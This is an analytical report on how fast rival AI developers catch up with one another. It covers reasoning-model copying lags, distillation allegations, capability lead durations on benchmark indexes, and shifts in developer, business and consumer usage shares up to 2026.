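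Other developers released their own reasoning models over the next nine months.

| Family | First public reasoning model | Release date | Copying lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 days |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 days |
| Grok | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 days |
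| Claude | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 days |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 days |

The median lag is 128 days. These dates mark each family's first reasoning model, which was not necessarily as good as OpenAI's, and some developers revealed little about how they trained the early versions. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released 46 days earlier.

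The short lags don't prove that anyone copied OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero, a version that had no examples of reasoning to imitate. It gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers, leaving it to work out how to reach them. The model's AIME score rose from about 16 to 71 percent. Moonshot published a similar training method at almost the same time as R1, and both companies had found that they didn't need some of the more complicated methods researchers had expected to use.

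o1 probably prompted several developers to rediscover its method, large-scale reinforcement learning. Once they knew that it worked, they could justify using a lot of compute on it and concentrate on working out the details. They also had years of published research to start from, including Google's 2022 work on getting models to write out their reasoning. A developer can't prevent this kind of rediscovery without hiding what its product can do.

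OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission. In a later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages it used for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers could explain why DeepSeek's earlier V3 model sometimes said that it was ChatGPT.

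The American agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions. The list also leaves out o1. It is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek's original breakthrough came from distillation, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are on the list, could have helped with other skills.

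The evidence is stronger for some later models. Anthropic attributes traffic to particular companies and alleges that Alibaba used the responses to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Test scores alone can't show whether a developer took an improvement from another model or discovered it independently, because either can produce the same score. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants the US to stay ahead in AI, accepts that Chinese developers have also made real engineering advances.

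### What open models inherit

Laufer and colleagues drew a family tree for each base model on Hugging Face, linking it to the models that people had made from it. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite's 18 direct descendants were 13 compressed copies and five fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own.

These trees group models by inherited parameters rather than by developer. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama, the resulting model joins Llama's tree even though Meta didn't make it. A new Qwen model that Alibaba trains from scratch starts another tree, even though it belongs to the same model family as the previous Qwen model.

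Models in the same family tree were much more alike than models chosen at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result. If two fine-tunes each changed 10 of their parent's 100 traits at random, each would differ from the parent in 10 traits and from the other in about 19. So people must have been changing the models in similar ways, for instance by limiting them to English.

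The study compared models' labels and documentation, including their licences, languages and tasks, but did not measure their abilities. Some of the apparent changes could just be the result of people copying the same template to describe their models. A fine-tune probably inherits more of its parent's abilities than its label suggests.

Parameters seldom pass between family trees. People can merge two models, for instance by averaging their parameters, but the models usually need to share a design and often a common ancestor. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent, and left them out of their analysis of resemblance. Distillation can cross from one tree to another, but a tree that tracks only parameters doesn't show it. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, for example, would appear under Qwen even though they learned to reason from R1.

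Researchers can also compare how models behave. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) measures how similarly models continue the same text, and its method recovered known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models. But a resemblance between families could come from distillation or from training on the same web pages.

Distillation can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also preferred owls, but generally only if both models had started from the same base model. Distillation between GPT and Qwen would therefore probably pass on the skills visible in the answers but not most of the hidden traits.

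### The falling cost of catching up

A follower also benefits if it needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same capability. Estimates of how quickly this requirement falls differ enormously:

- *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The range of uncertainty runs from 5 to 14 months.
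- Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year.
- Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the fall could be far faster.

A developer with a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a model can match that model after 27 months if the compute required falls 2.8-fold a year, after 20 months if it falls fourfold a year, and after 7 months if it falls 60-fold a year.

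The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Scher used scores on capability tests. Developers can raise those scores through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or by distilling a stronger model. Distillation takes little of the follower's own compute because someone else has already used compute to train the stronger model. This is why the agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading. As DeepSeek stated, that figure also left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

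The savings may also depend on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch from recurrent networks to transformers saved proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so small models had improved much more slowly than the usual estimates implied. A frontier rival might get the full benefit of a new method while a developer with a small budget gets much less.

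### What does not cross easily

A follower that learns the leader's methods still needs chips to use them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a leading and a following economic bloc under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. The leader gained lasting dominance without AI speeding up its own development in only 82 of them, about 2 percent. In almost all of those cases, the leader reinvested its income in hardware faster than the follower could respond. This could happen even when the technology spread fairly freely, but dominance gained this way typically took more than 14 years.

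User data passes only partly from one model family to another. A rival developer that buys old conversations can read what people asked and what the model answered, but it usually can't see what happened next, such as whether a programmer kept the code. It also can't run experiments on the leader's users.

Rivals also can't distil a model until they can query it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project called Q* had shown promise in mathematics. Reuters later linked this work to the reasoning project that became o1. Measured from the first report, DeepSeek took about a year to catch up, rather than 69 days. OpenAI could have kept o1 private for longer, but it couldn't have sold access to the model during that time.

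The leading American developers publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index's questions changed between the two editions.

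Chinese developers have remained more open. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed papers along with their models' parameters, so American developers can often learn more about their Chinese rivals' methods than those rivals can learn about theirs.

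## How long capability leads have lasted

If rivals take up most improvements within months, no model family should stay the most capable for long. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index seems to support this only partly. After GPT-4's 352 days in first place, 17 models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes these as 17 changes of lead. In about half of them, one OpenAI model replaced another, so those changes are not evidence that rivals were catching up.

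### The record by developer

The index scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a model needs at least four test results to get a score, but the tests can differ between models. The index can therefore cover a long period, even though the best models tend to max out any single test within one to three years.

The following table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates and merges consecutive leading models from the same developer. It ends on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

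| Developer | Model that took the lead | Start of lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
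| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |

Counted this way, the lead changed hands eight times. OpenAI lost and regained it four times, and its rivals never kept it for more than 12 weeks. Between the end of GPT-4's lead and 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model about 80 percent of the time, Anthropic 15 percent and Google 5 percent. The median lead after GPT-4 was about 11 weeks instead of 7, and three of OpenAI's leads lasted around six months or more.

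Some of the margins were very small. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and both outscored every earlier model. OpenAI kept the lead because its model scored 0.3 points higher than Anthropic's. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new tests, which can also change who led. In an earlier edition Gemini 3 Pro scored two points more than GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 would not have ended Google's lead in December 2025.

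The same scores show how long each developer took to match a particular OpenAI model.

| Developer | Days to match o1 (142.7 points) | Days to match GPT-5 (150.0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 98 | 103 |
| Anthropic | 156 | 182 |
| Alibaba | 220 | 285 |
| Meta | 477 | 244 |

Three of the four lags grew slightly between o1 and GPT-5, but this comparison covers only two models and depends on an exact threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 109 days after GPT-5 came out, and counting that as a match would make Anthropic's second lag shorter than its first. Still, the order is the same in both columns except for Meta, which suggests that some families consistently follow more quickly than others.

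### Changes since June 2026

Sources disagree on whether Anthropic's Fable 5 briefly ended OpenAI's lead. ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had given Fable 5 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, which would be Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's record of leads has GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 points and Fable 5 at 161.0, so by that record OpenAI never lost first place.

OpenAI was ahead again by July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol led Epoch AI's index when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 159. If Fable 5's lead counts, the lead had by then passed between developers ten times, and OpenAI had regained it five times.

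The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that also tests models, put Anthropic first in the same month, with 61 points for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 while costing about 40 percent as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. All three developers have been at or near the top within a few months, and which of them leads depends partly on the choice of tests.

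### A contest over several skills

An index that gives each model a single score can't show whether the families are becoming alike or only equally good. Raman and colleagues treat these as separate questions. They start from a model of competition in which each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding, mathematics and writing.

How well investment turns into skill depends on the developer. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of its investment:

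payoff = average over rivals of Σ wₖ × σ(θₖ − θₖ′) − cost.

Here θₖ is the developer's ability in skill k, θₖ′ is the rival's, and wₖ is that skill's weight in the evaluation. The function σ converts a difference in ability into a chance of winning, which is 50 percent when the abilities are equal.

If all developers turn investment into skill in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. If they differ enough, they can specialise completely. In one of the paper's examples, two developers each have a strong skill, in which a given investment yields four times as much as it would for the rival. At equilibrium, each invests only in its strong skill and wins two thirds of the comparisons in that skill and one third in the other. Another unit of investment in the weak skill would raise a developer's win rate by only half of what it costs.

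In a second, more surprising example, two developers with very different methods spend their money on different inputs but end up with nearly identical proportions of the two skills. The evaluation gives one skill almost twice the weight of the other, and each developer finds its own way to be good at the more heavily weighted skill. Models from different families can therefore have similar strengths without copying, simply because their developers face the same incentives.

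Raman and colleagues ask when developers that keep investing will converge in overall performance. Their catch-up condition is, roughly, that a developer improves each skill in proportion to how far it trails in that skill. The gaps between developers disappear in the long run if this condition holds and returns to investment diminish towards zero.

How long a lead lasts depends on both how fast the follower catches up and how fast the leader improves. Suppose a follower closes half of the gap with each release, but the leader gains 20 points between those releases. The gap settles at 40 points just before each of the follower's releases, because the follower then closes 20 points and the leader regains them before the next one. The gap disappears only if the leader's gains shrink toward zero.

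The paper also derives circumstances in which followers will catch up. In each period they close at least a fraction

β = pμ / (M + pμ)

of every gap. The term p is the smallest gain in win rate that a developer can expect from a small improvement, μ measures how much room a trailing developer has to improve relative to its gap, and M limits how steeply the cost of investment rises. If pμ equals M, followers close at least half of each gap. If M is three times as large as pμ, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

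The assumption about room to improve is the most doubtful one. Raman and colleagues say it becomes restrictive when a developer is far behind and extra investment achieves little. A developer that can't get enough chips might be in that position. Developers in the model also consider only the current period, so none would accept a loss now to pull ahead later.

### Ratings from LM Arena

The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings in eight categories that had consistent records. On the LM Arena scale, a 100-point advantage corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons, and a 200-point advantage to about 76 percent.

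The analysis covers 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, it compares the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement. The resulting coefficient is 0.48, or 4.8 points of improvement for every ten points of gap.

The calculation compares each developer with itself, because it allows each one its own usual rate of improvement in each category. If a company typically trails by 30 points in mathematics and improves by 10 at each release, the coefficient predicts an improvement of 14.8 when it trails by 40. A company can therefore close its unusually large gaps while keeping its ordinary ones, so the coefficient doesn't mean that developers halve their distance from the leader with every release.

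Noise in the ratings could produce the same pattern. If voters underrate a model's coding by chance, its gap looks too large, and its successor seems to improve a lot even if nothing has changed. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and compared ratings of the same models, so that any apparent catching up had to be noise, and found a coefficient of about 0.10. That test covered only a few months of 2025 and three of the eight categories, but noise seems too small to explain the whole effect.

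The coefficient was also positive in both years with enough data (0.46 for 2025 and 0.85 for 2026), and it was largest among developers with weaker models.

The coefficient is weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears, because a gap can be large either when the developer's old model is weak or when its best rival is strong. Raman and colleagues separated the two and found that developers improved more where they had been weak, but a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. If companies were mainly copying the leader in each category, a better leader would probably give them more to copy, so the result looks more like companies fixing their own weak spots. It can't rule out copying, though, because the calculation removes any improvement that all developers made in the same quarter, including any from a technique that spread to all of them at once.

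Overall ratings have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, its margin over the 20th by 61 percent, and its margin over the 50th by 66 percent. Part of this narrowing may come from the list getting longer, since the 50th of 400 models is nearer the top than the 50th of 100. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just the result of the top few companies releasing more versions.

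The families continued to differ in their strengths. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than expected from its overall rating in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. If these differences were random, hardly any combination would be so consistent, although some of the consistency may arise because a company's top model sometimes stays the same from one quarter to the next. Google and Meta tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests. These differences grew at first and then shrank, so they may not last.

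Use spread across more developers over the same period. The effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold, which is consistent with customers having more good alternatives. Models within 150 points of LM Arena's leader handled 70 percent of the tokens. This is a generous definition of the frontier, since a model 150 points behind loses about 70 percent of its comparisons with the leader. The figure is therefore compatible with Demirer and colleagues' finding that most tokens went to models well short of the best.

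Because competition and model development influence each other, Raman and colleagues don't claim that public rankings caused any of this. They also note that OpenRouter covers only part of the market and that some of its traffic comes from automatic routing, where no person chose the model. A difference in ratings doesn't necessarily matter to users either.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give the simplest measure of how long closed models keep their advantage, since anyone can use them once they catch up. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the period up to October 2025 was about three months. The difference is small enough that the lag may not have grown.

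Individual comparisons can give much longer lags. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, V4 scored slightly below GPT-5, which was already eight and a half months old.

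The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 was four points behind Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the difference between the two was not statistically significant on Witness, a private test based on interactive puzzle games. A company choosing a model for one kind of work might therefore see no lag, or one much longer than four months.

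Open-weight models have not yet taken the overall lead. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American.

### Short leads without diffusion

Frequent releases can produce short leads even if developers learn nothing from one another. Since September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year. Suppose two developers, A and B, each improve at that rate independently and release a model every four months, with A's releases two months before B's. Each new model scores 2.3 points more than the rival's latest, so the lead changes every two months.

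Now suppose that B's research is always a little more than two months behind A's. B's new models then never reach A's latest score, and A leads permanently. A small but steady advantage could therefore explain why OpenAI held first place for so much of the time while its rivals stayed close. The length of a lead depends heavily on release schedules, so it is a poor measure of the size of the leader's advantage.

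Ratings could also be close together because the tests have become too easy. Suppose one model wins 80 percent of comparisons against another on hard questions, but on easy questions both give equally good answers and people choose at random. If all questions are hard, the rating gap is about 240 points. If half are easy, it is about 108, and if four fifths are easy, it is about 42. As models improve, more of the questions people ask become easy for them, so ratings can converge even if the leader's advantage on hard questions stays the same.

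Some evidence suggests that saturation is not the whole explanation. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced three of its older tests with harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still almost level, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. If the easier tests had been hiding a large difference between them, the harder ones should have revealed at least some of it.

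Models with similar overall scores sometimes differ widely on a single difficult test. Claude Fable 5 was only 2.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, about two months of progress at the recent rate. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it solved 88 percent of problems and GPT-5.5 solved about 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, so GPT-5.5 failed about twice as often.

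The difference was larger still on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, then plan and carry out a series of moves. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was ahead of Opus 5 on Epoch AI's index. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, credited better reasoning. But ARC-AGI-3 was already public when Anthropic developed Opus 5, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than the earlier model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

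A small gap can also matter a lot on long tasks, because small differences in error rates add up over many steps. LM Arena mostly measures people's preferences between individual answers, so it could miss a gap that might be worth a lot to a company that uses agents.

Rankings also cover only the models that developers choose to enter. Raman and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that developers can manipulate leaderboards through their choice of entries, and that people can rig the votes. Random error in the ratings also helps a company that tests many versions. If ratings have a standard error of 10 points and a developer privately tests ten equally good versions, the highest-rated one will look about 15 points better than it is, on average.

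The most capable model may not be public. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's best released model, Claude Opus 4.7, by five points on Epoch AI's index. But Anthropic was withholding a stronger model, Mythos, and GPT-5.5 seemed similar to Mythos or slightly worse at carrying out cyberattacks, according to Transformer. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic's released models therefore partly reflected Anthropic's caution. OpenAI has since limited one of its own models, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers.

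Release delays can make the copying lag look shorter or longer than it is. If the leader keeps a new model private for three months and a follower releases its own after one month, the public lag is two months shorter than the real one. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the public lag is longer than the real one. The public lag matters more for market share, because users can only choose between released models. The real lag matters more if developers can use their private models to build better ones.

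## How users have divided among families since 2023

OpenAI has had the most capable released model for long periods, but GPT has not had the most users in every group. ChatGPT has led among consumers throughout, while Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place among software developers on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Surveys of large companies differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead.

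### Software developers

Demirer and colleagues measured each company's daily share of the tokens OpenRouter processed in 2025. Anthropic peaked at 50 percent early in the year. Google passed 40 percent by midyear, after releasing Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and DeepSeek peaked at 20 percent. No company steadily widened its lead. The leading company at any given time had between 25 and 50 percent of tokens, and the second largest had between 15 and 30 percent. Use has spread further since then, judging by the rise in the effective number of developers up to August 2026.

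Usage is much more concentrated within individual kinds of work than across OpenRouter as a whole. In translation, the Herfindahl index approached 0.8, which gives an effective number of about 1.25 competitors. In programming, health and marketing, it was between 0.3 and 0.5, equivalent to two or three competitors of equal size. So several families coexist on OpenRouter partly because they dominate different kinds of work. In December 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the twelve categories.

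A family can quickly lose its lead in a category. Programmers widely preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was free on Roo Code, a popular coding tool. Open-weight models' share of tokens also fell after that release, from 45 percent in August to 25 percent in December. They normally cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar capability, so a free closed model may have removed much of their appeal.

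OpenRouter is a small part of the market. It handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Microsoft's cloud service Azure handled that many in the second quarter alone. Nearly half of OpenRouter's recent use was for programming, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups. The 2026 journal version by Demirer and colleagues, which uses only the OpenRouter data, still reports frequent turnover among both models and companies.

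### What a new release displaces

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks three model releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. Developers adopted each new model quickly, and its use stabilized within a few weeks. But the releases had different effects on existing models.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. Demirer and colleagues later found that the older Sonnet lost almost exactly as many tokens as the newer one gained. The next release, Claude 4 Sonnet, also took usage mainly from its predecessor, but many customers kept using 3.7, perhaps because it was better at some tasks that standard tests don't measure.

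Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, was soon used more than any model Fradkin compared it with. As its use grew, token use did not fall for any of the others, even the older Gemini Flash. Fradkin interprets this as evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash greatly expanded the market.

OpenRouter was growing so fast that the absence of visible losses is weaker evidence than it seems. Its daily tokens rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion in those three months. At that rate, a model whose use stayed flat for 20 days would have lost about 30 percent of its share. Gemini 2.0 Flash could therefore have attracted many customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival, without any rival's use falling. The data can't show what those customers would have done without it.

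The third release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, hints at competition between families. Demand for DeepSeek's V3 and Claude 3.7 levelled off as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share, although demand for neither model changed suddenly on the day of the release.

Claude's customers were surprisingly loyal. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more and scored lower on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent without its extended reasoning, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. Only the first explanation would mean that programmers were getting the better model.

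### How many models firms use

Applications often use models from several families. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both Cline and Roo Code, two coding tools, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. SillyTavern, an app for conversations with fictional characters, relied mostly on DeepSeek and Claude. But each application has many users, so this mixture could arise even if each person used only one model.

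Azure's records are more informative because they track individual firms. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still relied on one model for more than 90 percent of their usage, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15 percent.

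These figures count individual models rather than families. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that moved some of its work from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would count as using two models. The records also exclude anything a firm bought elsewhere, such as Claude through Amazon. When GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell steeply, which is another case of replacement within a family.

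### Four counts of consumers

Estimates of ChatGPT's share of the consumer market range from under half to over four fifths. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counts unique users across apps and websites. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share by that measure fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) puts it at 46.4 percent at the end of May. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* also uses Sensor Tower's data, but counts only daily users of the mobile apps.

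| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of mobile apps (*Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*) | December 2025 | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Unique users, apps and web (Mehta) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits (Infobae) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Sessions, apps and web (*ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*) | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |

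Much of the 32-point difference between ChatGPT's shares in the first two rows, which are five months apart, comes from how often people use each assistant rather than from a loss of share. In December 2025, 43.5 percent of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it on a typical day, compared with 17 percent for Gemini. ChatGPT therefore had more than six times as many daily app users as Gemini, but only about two and a half times as many monthly ones.

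Sensor Tower's count of unique users also seems to include some people more than once. Mehta gives ChatGPT over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion, so the total appears to be the sum of all the assistants' audiences. Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well. ChatGPT's share then falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, even though all 100 people still use it.

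Counting sessions favours ChatGPT because its users return often. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions across apps and web in September 2026 but only 5.9 billion web visits, which suggests that about nine tenths of its use was in the app. Gemini is harder to measure because Google also builds it into Search, Chrome and its office software, and much of that use is probably missing from these counts.

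Rivals have reached many of ChatGPT's users but taken a much smaller share of their activity. Huang reports that people spend about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Claude's figure had risen by 40 minutes and Gemini's by 14, so the gap with ChatGPT may be shrinking.

### Whether rivals are still catching up

The trend is clearest in web visits, because Infobae reports the same measure at two dates. Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 71.8 to 56.4 percent, while Gemini's rose from 13.6 to 25 percent and Claude's from 2.3 to 9.6 percent. Gemini's growth advantage over ChatGPT was therefore about 0.08 a month, and Claude's was about 0.15. If both advantages lasted, Gemini and Claude would each match ChatGPT's web visits in about a year.

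There are already signs that they won't last. Asianet Newsable's *a16z report* describes a ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which cites data from the company YipitData. Claude's average daily desktop sessions fell in July and August 2026, and more of its American subscribers were cancelling. ChatGPT's sessions across apps and web had barely grown for seven months, but after OpenAI released new models in July, they rose by almost 20 percent to a record in September.

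The smaller assistants have lost share. DeepSeek, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity together had 11.4 percent of web visits in autumn 2025 and 8.1 percent a year later. Total visits grew a great deal in between, so their combined visits probably changed little. Web visits also understate Copilot's use, because people can use it inside Windows and Office without visiting its website.

Based on the daily revenue per user in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, ChatGPT earned about 97 percent of the combined app-store revenue of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in December 2025. Claude earned more than Gemini despite having about 25 times fewer users. By the autumn of 2026, Claude and Gemini had roughly equal numbers of paying American consumers, and ChatGPT had three times as many as either, or about 60 percent of the three assistants' total. The first share measures revenue and the second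 counts paying consumers, and app-store revenue excludes subscriptions bought on the web, so the difference can't be read as a 37-point fall.

Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, reports that 13 percent of Claude's users pay, the highest rate of any assistant. This helps explain how Anthropic can afford to develop new models despite Claude's small share of consumers, though the company also earns a lot from businesses.

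### New users or rivals' users

*Three Strategic Bets* compared daily app users in the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches between May 2023 and December 2025. The total across all seven assistants rose every time, by 13.7 percent on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3. Over the whole period, ChatGPT's share fell from 89 to 79 percent while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

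Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues conclude in the journal version of *Three Winning AI Strategies* that launches benefit the company that makes them without measurably harming rivals. But an assistant can gain users after a rival's launch and still gain fewer than it would have without that launch. Measuring that shortfall would require an estimate of how fast each assistant would otherwise have grown, which a comparison of the months before and after doesn't provide.

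The 13.7 percent estimate of what one launch adds is probably also too high. Fifteen successive increases of that size would have multiplied the market almost sevenfold, but it only roughly tripled. Launches often came close together, so the same growth counted towards more than one of them, as the study acknowledges.

It is also unclear whether launches attract new people. Total downloads rose after only half of them, and some of the increase in daily users may have come from existing users opening their assistant more often because it was in the news. Launches also seem to have become less effective for ChatGPT, the market leader. Its daily users grew 26.3 percent after o1-preview in September 2024, but only 5 percent after GPT-5 in August 2025.

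### The switch from ChatGPT to Claude

The most visible movement of users between families so far followed a dispute over military use and had little to do with capability. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and a boycott called "QuitGPT" began in late February.

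Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the week of 9 to 15 March, according to Huang. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, after which ChatGPT led every day, but by less than before. Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May.

In the University of Maryland's account of *Three Strategic Bets*, co-author Daniel McCarthy says that the dispute drew attention to AI assistants in general rather than simply moving users from one to another. He points out that OpenAI's active users stayed basically flat in the immediate aftermath while Anthropic's rose sharply. His explanation is plausible, but a flat total could also mean that as many people left ChatGPT as joined it, which would be a real loss to a rival for a product that had been growing quickly. The episode does show that millions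 of consumers could change assistants within weeks when they had a reason to, despite habit and saved conversations.

McCarthy and his co-authors warn that a slowdown could end this coexistence, and by some measures it has begun. Mehta reports that downloads and spending were rising more slowly in the first half of 2026, and that downloads in Asia fell by 3.3 percent in the first quarter, their first decline. But people were on course to spend about 36 billion hours in AI apps during the first half of the year, twice as many as a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz found that nearly half of American consumers use AI but only a quarter use it every day, so the families can still grow by getting occasional users to return more often.

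### Large companies

The two best-known surveys of large companies come from investors in the competing developers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025. It estimated that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models had risen from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 percent to 27 percent and Google's had risen from 7 percent to 21 percent.

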